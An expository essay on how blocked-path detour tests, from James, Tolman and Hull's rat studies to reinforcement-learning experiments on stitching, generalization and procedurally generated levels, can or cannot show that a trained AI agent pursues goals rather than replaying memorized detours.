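# Memorized detours and goal-directed rerouting in trained AI agents

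## The blocked-path test and the argument built on it

A blocked-path test is an experiment that closes an agent's usual way to an end and records whether the agent, which may be an animal, a person or a computer program, reaches the same end another way. The alternative course is a *detour*, and it need not run through space. For example, a program takes a detour when it cannot install a piece of software from its usual source and gets it from another. Psychologists have used such tests for about a century to look for purpose in animals. Inferring purpose this way is difficult with trained AI agents because an agent may have a *memorized detour*, one that its training already supplied, either as a specific route or as a fixed response to that kind of block. From the outside, this can look exactly like *replanning*, which means using information about what actions lead to in order to work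 out a new course after the old one fails.

### Fixed ends, varying means

The idea is older than the laboratory test. In *The Principles of Psychology*, a textbook he finished in 1890, James (1918) looked for a way to tell mental activity from mechanism. Iron filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never pass around its edge. Romeo also moves straight toward Juliet when nothing stands between them, but if someone builds a wall, he climbs it or finds another way. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely." Similarly, air bubbles under an upturned jar of water stay lodged there, while a frog in the same position explores until it gets out under the rim. James made the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means to them, his criterion for the presence of mind.

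James also recorded cases that make the criterion look less reliable. Physiologists of his day put acid on the right knee of a headless frog. The frog wiped it off with its right foot, and when they amputated that foot, it often used the left. So an animal without a brain can pass a blocked-path test. Some writers inferred that the frog had a purpose. James reported their reasoning without endorsing it, and a few pages later he compared the movements of a frog reduced to its spinal cord to those of a jumping-jack on a string. He also noted that acts first prompted by conscious intelligence can become automatic through habit and continue to serve the same ends.

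James was asking about minds. The question about AI agents is narrower: whether their behaviour is *goal-directed*, that is, chosen because it leads to a certain end. (Accounts of what this requires differ.)

### Three paths and a barrier

Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, and his colleague C. H. Honzik published the best-known laboratory version of the blocked-path test in 1930. *Formation of a Simple Cognitive Map by Rats* (Singer, Abroms and Zentall, 2006) reports that Tolman and Honzik trained rats to run to a single goal box by three paths of different lengths. After the rats had used all three, the experimenters closed the shortest, and the rats took the second shortest.

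A fixed order of preference would explain that result, but not what the rats did when the barrier was farther along. The middle path rejoined the shortest one before the goal, so Tolman and Honzik could put the barrier before or beyond the junction. When they put it beyond the junction, it blocked both paths, and the rats skipped the middle path and went directly to the longest, the only one still open. According to *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*, which describes a simulation of the task, the hypothesis behind the design was that rodents can predict the outcomes of alternative routes. A rat that could do so would have no reason to try a path leading to the barrier it had just met.

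The choice was informative because the experimenters knew which paths a rat had run and decided which barriers it met. Much animal research of the period depended on this kind of control over the animals' experience. Dewsbury (2000), in *Comparative cognition in the 1930s*, quotes a 1935 textbook on studies "designed to exclude learning as the determining process." Norman Maier, who co-wrote the textbook, let rats learn to get from a table to other parts of a room. Separately, he guided them from the floor up a stand and along a raised walkway to food on a screened-off corner of the same table. When he then put them on the table, on the wrong side of the screen, they climbed down and came back up by the walkway, though they had practised the two halves of that journey only separately.

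Singer and colleagues point out that Tolman and Honzik's rats, by contrast, had already run every path they chose, so the 1930 experiment did not test whether a rat could pick a new one. To test this, they taught rats to find food in the centre box and one side box of a three-armed maze, keeping shut the alleys that joined the boxes directly. They then closed both side arms and opened the alleys, so that a rat in the centre box had to choose between two passages it had never entered. When the arms all looked alike, ten rats chose correctly on 49% of trials, which is chance. In a further experiment, the researchers lined one side arm with sheet metal and the other with wire mesh, neither visible from the centre box. This time 15 of 20 rats chose correctly on the first test, and 62.4% of choices were correct over nine tests. Both side boxes held food during tests, so the rats could not have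 learned the right answer from the tests. This is evidence that the rats knew something about the layout, though the effect is not large for a two-way choice.

A more famous test of unpractised routes has held up less well in later research. In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues closed a familiar route and offered rats many new ones. The most popular choice was a path leading toward the place where the food had been, though fewer than half of the rats took it. *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* describes an unsuccessful attempt to get the same result from people in a virtual maze with eighteen new routes. Duvelle and Grieves, in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, found in a meta-analysis that the effect replicates poorly. They also point out that Tolman's rats had been pretrained in a maze of 17 T-shaped units. The original publication does not specify the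 details of that procedure, so even for this laboratory experiment the record of what the animals had already learned is incomplete.

### Hull's rival explanation

Clark Hull, a psychologist who tried to derive complex behaviour from conditioned reactions, thought habits could explain detours. In *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning* (1934), he defined a habit family as two or more sequences of acts that start from the same stimulus and end in the same reaction. For example, a walker who meets a pool on a footpath can go round it to the left or right and rejoin the path either way. The sequences in a family are ranked by strength, and the shorter ones usually rank higher because, on Hull's account, a reward strengthens the first step of a short route more than the first step of a long one.

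Hull derived the animal's behaviour at a barrier from this ranking. In a second instalment under the same title, he supposed that frustrating a habitual act produces inhibition, much as a conditioned reaction fades when the experimenter stops rewarding it. In his worked example, which uses invented numbers, the tendency to push on down a blocked alley starts at about 32 units, and the competing tendency to leave by another path has a strength of 14. Frustration weakens the forward tendency. Once that tendency falls below 14, the animal turns round and takes the other path, without ever comparing the routes or consulting a plan.

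To explain the 1930 result, Hull also had to assume that inhibition acquired on one path transfers to another path with the same final stretch. A barrier beyond the junction then weakens the habits of taking the shortest and middle paths, which leaves the habit of taking the longest path as the strongest. He gave this explanation in a few sentences, after the fact, and did not derive it in detail. Even so, it accounts for the same choice that a rat predicting outcomes would make, so the choice alone does not show which explanation is right. Hull proposed the habit hierarchy as one of the mechanisms that make up insight, so he was not denying that animals have it.

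Two of Hull's hypotheses matter beyond rats. He held that a rat enters its first maze with a "vast repertoire" of locomotor habits from running about in free space, any of which might carry it from start to goal. If so, a path that is new in the maze may not be new to the rat. He also held that when one member of a habit family succeeds in a new situation, the learning transfers to the other members without practice. If that is right, habits can produce a route that the animal never practised. Hull suggested testing the first hypothesis by rearing rats in the dark in a hammock, with their legs on a small treadmill so that they move without going anywhere, and seeing whether the effects weaken.

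### What training does to a neural network

The AI agents are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called *weights*. The network's input is what the agent observes and anything it remembers, and its output is an action or a probability for each possible action. This mapping from input to output is the agent's *policy*. Training changes the policy by adjusting the weights.

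In *reinforcement learning*, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total *reward* the agent can expect. Reward is a number that scores what happens after the agent acts. This process does not require the agent to represent the reward or the designers' goal. Reward shapes the policy from outside, roughly as food shapes habits in Hull's theory.

There are two broad ways to learn from reward, and they respond differently to a block. A *model-free* learner does without a description of how the environment works. One common version stores a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and corrects it after every step:

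$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the agent's new situation, and $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the speed of correction. If someone closes a corridor, the values of the actions leading into it are out of date. They fall only as the agent runs into the barrier and the correction spreads back to earlier actions, one step at a time. A *model-based* learner stores what each action leads to, so it can delete the closed step and recompute the route.

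People seem to plan detours using something like a learned model of the environment. In *The detour problem in a stochastic environment*, Fakhari, Khodadadi and Busemeyer (2017) had participants cross a grid of 28 cells with hidden obstacles and uncertain losses. After a long practice phase, they closed the best route on about a third of the test trials. In the first of three experiments, the better of the two remaining routes was the longer one, with an expected value of 48 points against 38.8, so taking the next shortest path would have cost participants money. The researchers fitted twelve models of how people learn and choose to the trials without blocks, then used each one to predict the trials with blocks. Model-based learning predicted those trials best. This is better evidence than a detour by itself, because the rival models were also tested on trials they had not been fitted to.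 However, in two of the experiments the start and goal stayed fixed through 40 test trials, 13 of them with a block, so participants could practise the detour during the test.

An immediate detour does not prove that an agent is a model-based learner, because a model-free agent can learn to make one too. Suppose a model-free agent is trained in corridors that sometimes contain barriers. If it can see the barriers, it can learn separate values for blocked corridors and turn aside as soon as it sees a barrier.

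Many agents also learn from records. Developers train a language model by adjusting its weights to make each next word in a text more probable, given the words before it. They can do the same with recorded *trajectories*, which are sequences of observations and actions from people or other programs. When the records contain a failed command followed by a workaround, the network learns the workaround too.

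The *training distribution* is the set of situations that come up in training, each with its frequency. *Training coverage*, the term used from here on, is the range of situations and responses that occurred in training. One person could record a maze rat's coverage in a notebook, but a network's may include millions of simulated episodes or more text than anyone could read. A network also differs from a rat because developers usually freeze its weights before a test. Its policy then no longer changes, so what the agent does at a barrier depends on that fixed policy and on what it observes and remembers during the test.

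### The argument

With these terms in place, the inference from a detour to a goal looks like this:

- P1. Someone blocked the agent's usual path, and the agent reached the same end another way.
- P2. Training did not supply the alternative.
- P3. Pursuit of the end is the best explanation of an alternative that training did not supply.
- Conclusion. The agent pursues the end.

P1 is an observation, but the time an animal takes to reroute matters. *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance* describes 14 mice whose best route was blocked by a barrier. Three settled on the second shortest route and eleven on a longer one around the edge with fewer choice points, which took them 10.4 days on average. All of them reached the same end another way, but ten days is plenty of time for trial and error. Singer and colleagues therefore require an animal to use the alternative efficiently, without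 discovering it by repeated attempts.

When the agent is a network, the argument depends mostly on P2. If P2 is read too broadly, it is always false, because training produced the whole policy and every action of an agent with frozen weights comes from that policy. P2 must therefore mean only that training contained neither this route nor a fixed response to this kind of block. Memorization in this sense is a matter of degree.

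P3 is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how complete the list of rival explanations is. One rival is chance. A more serious one is Hull's transfer between habits, which would let an agent take an unpractised route without pursuing the end in any sense beyond having a ranked set of habits. Someone can therefore accept that the detour was new and still reject the conclusion.

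The usual objection to P2 is that the agent met such blocks in training, so its detour is no sign of a goal. If training did supply the detour, P2 is false and the argument fails, but the agent may still be pursuing the end. To show that the detour is no sign of a goal, the critic needs a further premise, that an agent which learned a response in training does not select it because of where it leads. This premise may hold for some agents, but it is not obvious in general and needs its own defence. Romeo could have climbed the wall every night for a week and still be climbing it to reach Juliet. Tolman and Honzik's rats had run all three paths before the test, and the case for their having a goal depended on which familiar path they took when the barrier moved, not on their finding a new one.

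## What makes a detour memorized

A detour is memorized if training supplied the response and the agent now reproduces it instead of working it out. The training record can show only whether training supplied the response, because an agent may have met a block a thousand times and still compute a route around it the next time. In intermediate cases, training supplied parts of the detour but not the whole.

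### A junction with four corridors

Suppose an agent starts every episode at a junction. Corridors A, B and C lead to the goal in 6, 8 and 12 steps, and D is a dead end. The agent can see a map of the whole layout, but the map does not show barriers. Barriers stand at the mouths of corridors, so the agent is still at the junction when it discovers one by bumping into it. During training, a barrier closes A in 1,000 of 10,000 episodes, and no barrier ever closes B.

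At least three different agents could come out of this training:

- A table stores one action for each combination of position and last collision. For the junction with no collision, the entry is "enter A". For the junction after a collision at A, it is "enter B".
- A rule ignores the map. When something stops the agent, it goes back to the junction if necessary and tries the next opening clockwise. From A, the openings come in the order B, D, C.
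- A planner deletes the closed corridor from the map and computes the shortest route that is left.

| Agent | A closed | A and B closed |
|---|---|---|
| Table | takes B | has no trained entry |
| Rule | takes B | walks to the end of D, then takes C |
| Planner | takes B | takes C |

With A closed, all three bump into the barrier and then take B. Their paths are identical, so repeating this test would never distinguish them.

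Closing both A and B distinguishes a memorized detour from goal-directed rerouting. The table's entry for the junction after a collision at B was never trained, because no training episode included such a collision. The agent's next move therefore depends on that entry's initial value. If the value is "enter A", the agent alternates between bumping into A and B forever.

The rule and the planner both reach the goal, so counting only successes would not distinguish them. The walk into D distinguishes them only because the map shows that D is a dead end. Without the map, a planner would have had no reason to prefer C.

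Hull's ranked habits, in the order A, B, C, would also lead an agent straight to C, so that choice alone does not establish planning. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could keep A and B closed and open the far end of D, so that the map shows a 9-step route through it. A planner would then take D, while an agent following the ranked habits would still take C.

### From stored routes to replanning

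The table holds a *stored route*. The rule is a *fixed response to a type of block*, which also works at junctions the agent has never visited. Its detours there are still memorized because the response came from training, even though the path is new.

A *blend* is a response that lies between those learned for trained cases. A robot that has learned to steer round boxes one metre and three metres away may handle a box at two metres by doing something in between. This works only where the correct response changes smoothly with the situation. A robot that averaged entering A and entering B would hit the wall between them, and one that averaged passing a box on the left and passing it on the right would hit the box.

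Blends and replays can look alike, but it is possible to measure the difference. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, studied a type of robot controller that starts from random noise and refines it into a sequence of actions. They trained one to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different position, and then scored its behaviour in new situations:

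$$S = 1 - \frac{d(\tau, \tau_1)}{d(\tau_1, \tau_2)}$$

Here $\tau$ is the new action sequence, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the closest and second-closest training sequences, and $d$ is the average distance between matched points. An exact replay of $\tau_1$ scores 1, and an equal blend of $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ scores 0.5.

When the cup stood between trained positions, the controller's motion closely matched one of the four neighbouring demonstrations rather than blending them. When He and colleagues replaced one camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog, the controller still produced a near copy of a training sequence. A controller can therefore repeat a memorized response in a new situation, so a test for memorized detours needs to check whether the detour, as well as the block, was absent from training. However, the study used small datasets, and He and colleagues expect that controllers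 trained on much more data may generalize properly.

A detour can also be a new combination of trained parts. Suppose that in some episodes the agent walked from the junction to the middle of C, and in others from the middle of C to the goal. It has then practised both halves of C but never the whole, like Maier's rats with their walkway. Reinforcement learning researchers call this *stitching*. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) classify stitching by what training contained. In exact stitching, one trained path ends at a waypoint where another begins. In generalized stitching, no trained paths share a waypoint that would join the start to the goal, so the agent has to bridge a gap.

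The experiments on both kinds of stitching used a grid where an agent picks up boxes and puts them down at target positions. For exact stitching, the agent learned to move boxes between adjacent quarters of the board and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. For generalized stitching, some boxes started on their targets during training, but none did during the test.

A new combination does not show that the agent planned during the test. The temporal-difference updates given earlier for $Q(s,a)$ pass value back one step at a time. If the agent is learning values for reaching the goal, value from the second half of C passes back through the midpoint into the first half. By the test, the agent may already have stored the correct action for the junction, even though no episode covered the whole route.

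*Monte Carlo* methods lack this mechanism. They learn from the total reward that followed each action, and pass nothing from one path to another. Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that they still stitched in the generalized test, often nearly as well as temporal-difference methods, although methods without the mechanism had long been assumed unable to stitch. Enlarging the network that estimates values made more difference than changing the method. Exact stitching broke down quickly as the number of boxes grew, even with temporal-difference learning, partly because the agent reached arrangements that were absent from training.

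Other work gives the mechanism a larger role. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) describes models that predict which places an agent will reach, trained on maze paths that covered at most four cells. A Monte Carlo version reproduced the training paths but did not join them. Versions trained with temporal-difference learning predicted places that no single training path reached, and using their predictions as extra practice goals improved the agents' performance on stitching tasks. These models predict places rather than values, which may explain part of the disagreement. In both studies, though, agents covered routes that no training episode had contained in full.

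That leaves *replanning*, which *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) isolates in a simulated test. An agent first learned the shortest path to a reward. The researchers then added a barrier and repeatedly placed the agent right beside it, so that it learned only about that one closed step. Finally, they put it back at the start.

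As expected, a learner with stored values headed for the barrier, while a model-based planner took the detour at once. A learner with a *successor representation*, which stores how much time it expects to spend in each place from here on, also headed for the barrier, though it could adapt to a newly placed reward. Russek and colleagues tried a wide range of settings and found none that let the failing learners pass the detour test.

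The separation is clean only if training contained no such barrier. A learner with stored values can also pass if it has practiced with the barrier, as the table does when A is closed.

Even without much practice, behaviour may not fit either extreme. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) trained nine rats and 18 people in an open square, then removed parts of the floor to make 25 successive layouts, with ten trials on each. They compared every path with the choices of three simulated learners. The learner that used a successor representation fitted best on 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials, ahead of those that used stored values or full planning. The study compared only these three, so another model could fit better. It told them apart using whole paths from 250 trials, because a single success at a single barrier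 would have fitted all three.

### States that training could not reach

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to grade an agent's abilities that doesn't require its training record. They divide an environment's possible states into three sets. The agent encounters *on-policy* states when it follows its own policy from the start. It could reach *off-policy* states by acting differently, but does not. *Unreachable* states are valid, but no policy reaches them from the start.

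An agent that follows its trained policy at the junction never stands in corridor C, but it could walk there, so standing in C is off-policy. A junction with both A and B closed is unreachable, because no action of the agent's can put a barrier across B.

The grades concern agents that estimate the value of states. Let $\hat v(s)$ be the agent's estimate of the reward it will collect from state $s$, $v_\pi(s)$ the reward it does collect on average under its policy $\pi$, and $v^*(s)$ the most that any policy could collect. An agent has high *repetition* performance if, for small tolerances $\delta$ and $\beta$,

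$$|\hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)| < \delta \quad \text{and} \quad v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) < \beta \quad \text{for every on-policy state } s.$$

In words, the agent predicts its own results accurately and does nearly as well as possible. *Interpolation* requires the same in off-policy states, and *extrapolation* requires it in unreachable ones. Both are also stricter because the inequalities must hold for every action, with $v(s)$ replaced by $q(s,a)$, the value of first taking action $a$.

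Witty and colleagues show why the distinction matters with a small gridworld. The agent always starts in the same cell and moves right at every step, either straight or diagonally up or down, so it can never get to the upper left corner, even though it could reach the goal from there. If an agent that stores its values in a table explores until it has visited every reachable cell many times, its values become correct in all of those cells. It then passes repetition and interpolation and fails only extrapolation. But it can't apply what it learns in one cell to another, and most people would not say that it generalizes.

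A detour through off-policy states is therefore weak evidence against memorization, because the agent may have visited those states while exploring during training. A detour through unreachable states is stronger evidence, and experimenters can produce such states by editing a simulator. However, Witty and colleagues count a state as reachable only if some policy encounters it with more than a certain small probability, so a very long training run could still include a few rare states that count as unreachable.

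They applied the scheme to Amidar, an Atari game in which the player runs along the lines of a grid. The player earns reward the first time it covers each line segment and loses on contact with any of five enemies. They built a copy of the game that let them change one element at a time, and trained deep Q-networks, which estimate $Q(s,a)$ from the screen's pixels. The main agent's reward levelled off after about 50 million actions.

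To produce off-policy states, the researchers handed the agent control partway through games played by people or by other trained agents, or after 10 or 20 random moves. To produce unreachable ones, they made five kinds of change before play began:

- They removed one to four enemies.
- They moved one enemy up to 20 steps along its path.
- They added a line segment.
- They marked one to four segments as already covered.
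- They started the player in a random place.

In one example, marking a single segment as covered cut the agent's reward by a factor of about ten, even though this brought it closer to finishing the level. Overall, marking segments as covered and starting the agent in random places hurt its performance most. In those games the agent mostly stood still, and it often lost without covering any segments. It also overestimated how well it would do in off-policy and unreachable states, while in ordinary play its errors were small and included both overestimates and underestimates.

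Agents trained on boards with covered segments earned 77% of the main agent's normal reward, and agents trained with random starting places earned 90%, so difficulty alone would not explain a low score by the main agent in those games. In games with fewer enemies, even agents trained on those games earned only 14%, so a low score there is hard to interpret.

These results fit an agent that has stored responses to particular screens, but they do not prove it, because an agent that could plan would also fail if its network misread the altered screen. In fact, the states that hurt performance most were also far from the training states in the network's internal representation. Starting each training episode with 50 random actions nearly doubled the agent's reward in every unreachable condition, even though all the extra states this added to training were reachable.

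The Amidar experiment is old, but the weakness has persisted in agents of this kind. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, changed 15 Atari games, mostly in ways that made them easier. In one, the player crosses a road on which all the cars have stopped. Most people's scores went up on 13 of the games. The most robust agent that learned from pixels lost more than half its performance on 10 of them. Each of these agents had trained on a single unchanging game, where stored responses can work well, so the result may not hold for agents with more varied training.

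### Unfamiliar walls

Passing a test in an unfamiliar place does not show that an agent replans, either. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to walk to a given point in virtual copies of real houses. The agents received only the goal's coordinates and a running measure of their own movement. Without sight or touch, they could detect a wall only when a step failed to move them forward.

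In 18 houses not used in training, the agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes. They did so largely by following walls, even though the reward favoured short paths. Following a wall is a sensible way to find where it ends for an agent that cannot see and does not know the house.

The agents had never been in these houses, so the detours could not have come from a stored route, but they could have come from a fixed response to a type of block. Engineers have long used Bug algorithms, in which an agent heads straight for the goal and, on hitting a wall, follows it until the way is clear. Wijmans and colleagues ran one that was given the direction to turn, left or right, at each wall, and it reached the goal every time. A few lines of code and a hint about direction are therefore enough to get an agent around obstacles it has never encountered.

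The same design can also produce stored routes. In a control experiment, the researchers trained an agent in only one house and gave it fixed coordinates, so each pair of numbers always referred to the same spot. The agent learned the shortest paths and did not follow walls. It succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one. The network's architecture was unchanged, so the difference came from the training conditions.

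The agents trained in many houses seem to have learned more than a wall-following rule. Their paths were 62.9% as efficient as the shortest ones, with failures counted as zero, against 46% for the Bug algorithm with its helper. Their performance also improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 past steps.

To find out what the first agent's memory held at the end of a journey, the researchers copied it into a second agent, which then made the same journey. The second agent took shortcuts and skipped the first agent's wandering. It was 13 percentage points more efficient than a similar agent that started with an empty memory, so the copied memory contained usable information about the layout. However, the second agent had been trained separately to use such memories, so this does not show that the first agent used layout information when it met a wall.

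These agents' detours are hard to classify as memorized or planned. They followed new paths, and the agents had some information that a planner could use. But much of what the agents did at unfamiliar walls was what they had learned to do at walls in training.

### Familiar under one description, new under another

Those walls were new as parts of a particular floor plan, but obstacles that stop a forward step were among the most common things in training.

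Let a description $\phi$ be any way of sorting situations into types. A situation $s$ is familiar under $\phi$ if training contained some situation $s'$ with $\phi(s') = \phi(s)$. Almost nothing is familiar if $\phi$ records every pixel, while no block is new if $\phi$ records only that something is in the way. The claim that a block was absent from training is therefore incomplete unless it specifies $\phi$.

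Closing A and B together at the junction creates a new arrangement of barriers. It also creates a new combination of position and last collision, which is why the table fails. The clockwise rule works as before because it responds only to the corridor just tried being closed, which is not new.

Even a state that the agent could not have reached in training may be familiar in this way. *Explore-Go* (2024) discusses agents that face a background colour they never met in training. Every such state is unreachable, but in many of them the right action, such as going down, is the same as in familiar states. *Explore-Go* proposes that an agent trained on many different states where going down is right is more likely to learn to ignore the colour. This could also explain why random starting moves helped in Amidar. The box-moving experiments are similar, because in the generalized test the starting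 and goal arrangements were each familiar and only their pairing was new.

Whether a test situation counts as new depends on which rival explanation is being tested. For a stored route, it is enough that the agent has never met the layout. For a stored table, the agent's position and memory must form a combination that did not occur in training. A rule as broad as "try the next opening" covers every closed corridor, so using stranger barriers does not help to test it. Evidence against such a rule has to come from a case where the rule and a planner would lead to different choices, as when D comes before C. The blind agents were tested in houses with unfamiliar floor plans, but they had already learned to move around places with walls, so their 95.1% success rate is evidence against stored routes but not against wall-following.

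## Procedurally generated levels and the blocks they already contain

An agent that trains in a single house can store the routes through it, so researchers want many layouts. An easy way to get them is *procedural generation*, in which an algorithm makes random choices to build the environments, usually called levels. Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, give the standard rationale that variation between levels prevents an agent from memorizing specific trajectories. With enough levels, this is largely true of stored routes. However, the algorithm also places obstacles in the levels, so an agent may have gone around thousands of blocks in training before anyone tests it on one.

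### From a seed to a maze

A generated level starts from a *seed*, usually a whole number. A random-number routine turns the seed into a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. The generator uses this sequence to set whatever its rules leave open, such as the size of the maze or the position of the goal. The same seed always gives the same level, so developers can keep test levels separate from training levels by reserving some seeds for testing.

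Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, describe several sets of rules for mazes. One of the most common, Kruskal's algorithm, works like this:

1. Divide a square into rooms, with a wall between every two neighbouring rooms.
2. Pick a wall at random. If no route yet joins the rooms on its two sides, remove it. Otherwise leave it standing.
3. Repeat until every room is connected to every other.
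4. Put the start and the goal in two rooms chosen at random.

A maze of 10 by 10 rooms begins with 180 inner walls. Joining all 100 rooms without making a loop takes exactly 99 openings, so 81 walls remain and block 45% of the moves between neighbouring rooms. If the goal were five rooms due east of the start and walls opened independently of one another, the straight route would be clear in about one maze in twenty ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). In the other nineteen, the agent would have to go around at least one wall, even though nobody placed a wall there to test it.

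Some mazes have exactly one route between any two rooms. An agent that trains in these mazes will meet dead ends in every level but never have two open routes to the same goal. Closing a passage on the only route would make the goal unreachable, so researchers must add loops before they can run a blocked-path test.

A level generator's rules determine which blocks an agent meets. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. Maze generates its levels with Kruskal's algorithm. Chaser uses the same algorithm, then removes walls until no dead ends remain. However many levels an agent plays, it will never meet a dead end in Chaser or a loop in Maze.

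More recent generators add equally short routes and doors that open and close. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026) started from an established dataset of mazes with one solution each, and needed a custom generator to produce rings, staircases and combs with several equally short routes. *HRM-Agent* (2025) describes random mazes with five doors, each of which has a 5% chance of opening or closing at every update. At least one door therefore changes about every four or five updates, so an agent training there will often have its route close while it is moving. The stated purpose was to make the agent learn to plan. There are so many possible mazes that the agent is unlikely to store a route for each, but it could also learn to wait until a closed door reopens.

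### How much practice the levels give

Suppose an agent's response depends only on which of the eight cells around it are walls. There are $2^8 = 256$ possible patterns. If the agent trains on 10,000 levels with 100 open cells each and visits every open cell, it sees one of these patterns a million times in total. If all the patterns were equally common, it would see each about 3,900 times. A test level can therefore have a new layout and still consist entirely of patterns the agent has seen thousands of times.

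In fact the patterns are far from equally common, and many never occur. Take a Kruskal maze drawn on a grid in which every other cell is a room, with walls and passages in between:

- The diagonal neighbours of a room are always wall, and at least one of its four direct neighbours is open. That allows 15 patterns.
- A passage has a room at each end and a wall on either side, so only its four diagonal neighbours vary. That allows 16 patterns for each of the two directions a passage can run.
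- Two of these patterns occur both in rooms and in passages, so the total is $15 + 32 - 2 = 45$.

The generator will never produce the other 211 patterns, such as a single pillar in an open space, no matter how many levels it makes. But the 45 include a room with only one opening, and every loop-free maze has at least two such rooms. An agent also sees this pattern around it when someone closes the corridor in front of it, so the most obvious way to block a path in a maze produces a local view that the agent met in every training level.

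Rare patterns may be missing from the training levels. If a pattern turns up once in a million views on average, there is about a 37% chance that 10,000 levels contain no example of it. With 100,000 levels, that chance is below 0.01%. An agent that handles such a pattern well may have had little or no practice with it, which makes its success more interesting. Held-out levels will hardly ever test this, because the pattern is just as rare in them. On average, 1,000 test levels would contain it about 0.1 times. A high average score is therefore almost no evidence of how well an agent handles rare patterns.

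The count applies only to responses that depend on the eight nearest cells. An agent that sees a 9-by-9 patch has 80 cells around it, which allow about $10^{24}$ patterns in principle, and memory would let it distinguish even more situations. So the count shows that the agent would have had plenty of practice at applying a simple local rule, but not that it has practised every situation it can distinguish.

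Researchers who study generalization therefore make modest claims about what held-out levels show. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) conclude that when an agent trains on everything a generator can make except a few held-out seeds, testing on those seeds does not test for generalization "beyond avoiding memorising". They add that when a seed is the only control, researchers cannot measure the effect of one feature without labelling the levels or taking the generator apart. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) likewise describes Procgen as a test on "unseen levels with the same underlying mechanics."

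### How many levels it takes to stop storing them

Testing agents on held-out levels was an advance, because researchers had usually tested them on the environments they trained in. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much difference holding out levels made. In 2018 they built CoinRun, a simple game in which the player starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to collect a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward, and touching an obstacle is fatal. To make a level, the generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the number and size of the sections and the frequency of obstacles.

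The researchers trained nine agents, eight of them on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. The ninth got a new seed every episode, so it saw about two million different levels. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. They did this with two network designs, and later ran a similar experiment on RandomMazes, a set of Kruskal mazes in which the agent sees only the 9-by-9 patch around it. The table gives average scores, out of 100, on training and unseen levels.

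| Training levels | CoinRun, smaller network | CoinRun, larger network | RandomMazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 | not run |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 97.7 / 84.8 | 92.1 / 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 92.9 / 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 99.2 / 87.5 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 | 98.8 / 99.4 |

Agents trained on 100 levels were nearly perfect on those levels but failed about a third of new ones. Cobbe and colleagues found that the smaller network overfit substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still overfit somewhat with 16,000. In the mazes, the gap in performance between training levels and new ones was still several points at 32,000 levels and disappeared only at 128,000.

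An agent trained on a few hundred levels may thus owe much of its success to what it memorized about them. Memorized levels cannot explain the results of the agents trained on an unlimited set of levels, because they did as well on new levels as on old ones, but fixed responses still could. In CoinRun, an agent that always runs right and jumps over obstacles would pass held-out levels even if it was not pursuing the coin. Moving the coin would distinguish this agent from one that was.

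A fixed response could do well in the mazes too. An agent that follows one wall of a loop-free maze always reaches the goal, and walks through each passage at most twice, once in each direction. In a maze of 21 by 21 cells, which has 11 by 11 rooms, the full tour takes 480 steps. RandomMazes had a time limit of 500 steps and mazes of up to 25 by 25 cells, so a wall-follower could run out of time only in the largest few sizes. Nobody has shown that the trained agents followed walls, and Cobbe and colleagues describe their behaviour after enough training as close to optimal. But a score of 99 on unseen mazes would not by itself distinguish them from a wall-follower.

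Procgen extended the measurements to 16 games. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on old ones. Cobbe and colleagues also ran a control experiment in which every episode went through the same levels in the same order. An agent moved on when it completed a level and started again from the beginning when it failed. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers then put the levels in random order, almost nothing the agents had learned carried over. The training runs alone would not have revealed this, because in them the agents got past one obstacle after another.

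*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still follows the practice of holding out levels, training on the first 200 levels of each Procgen game and testing on later ones. With only 200 training levels, an agent can easily memorize routes. This is partly the point, since a method that generalizes from those levels has to do something other than memorize them.

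### Reaching the goal without using the map

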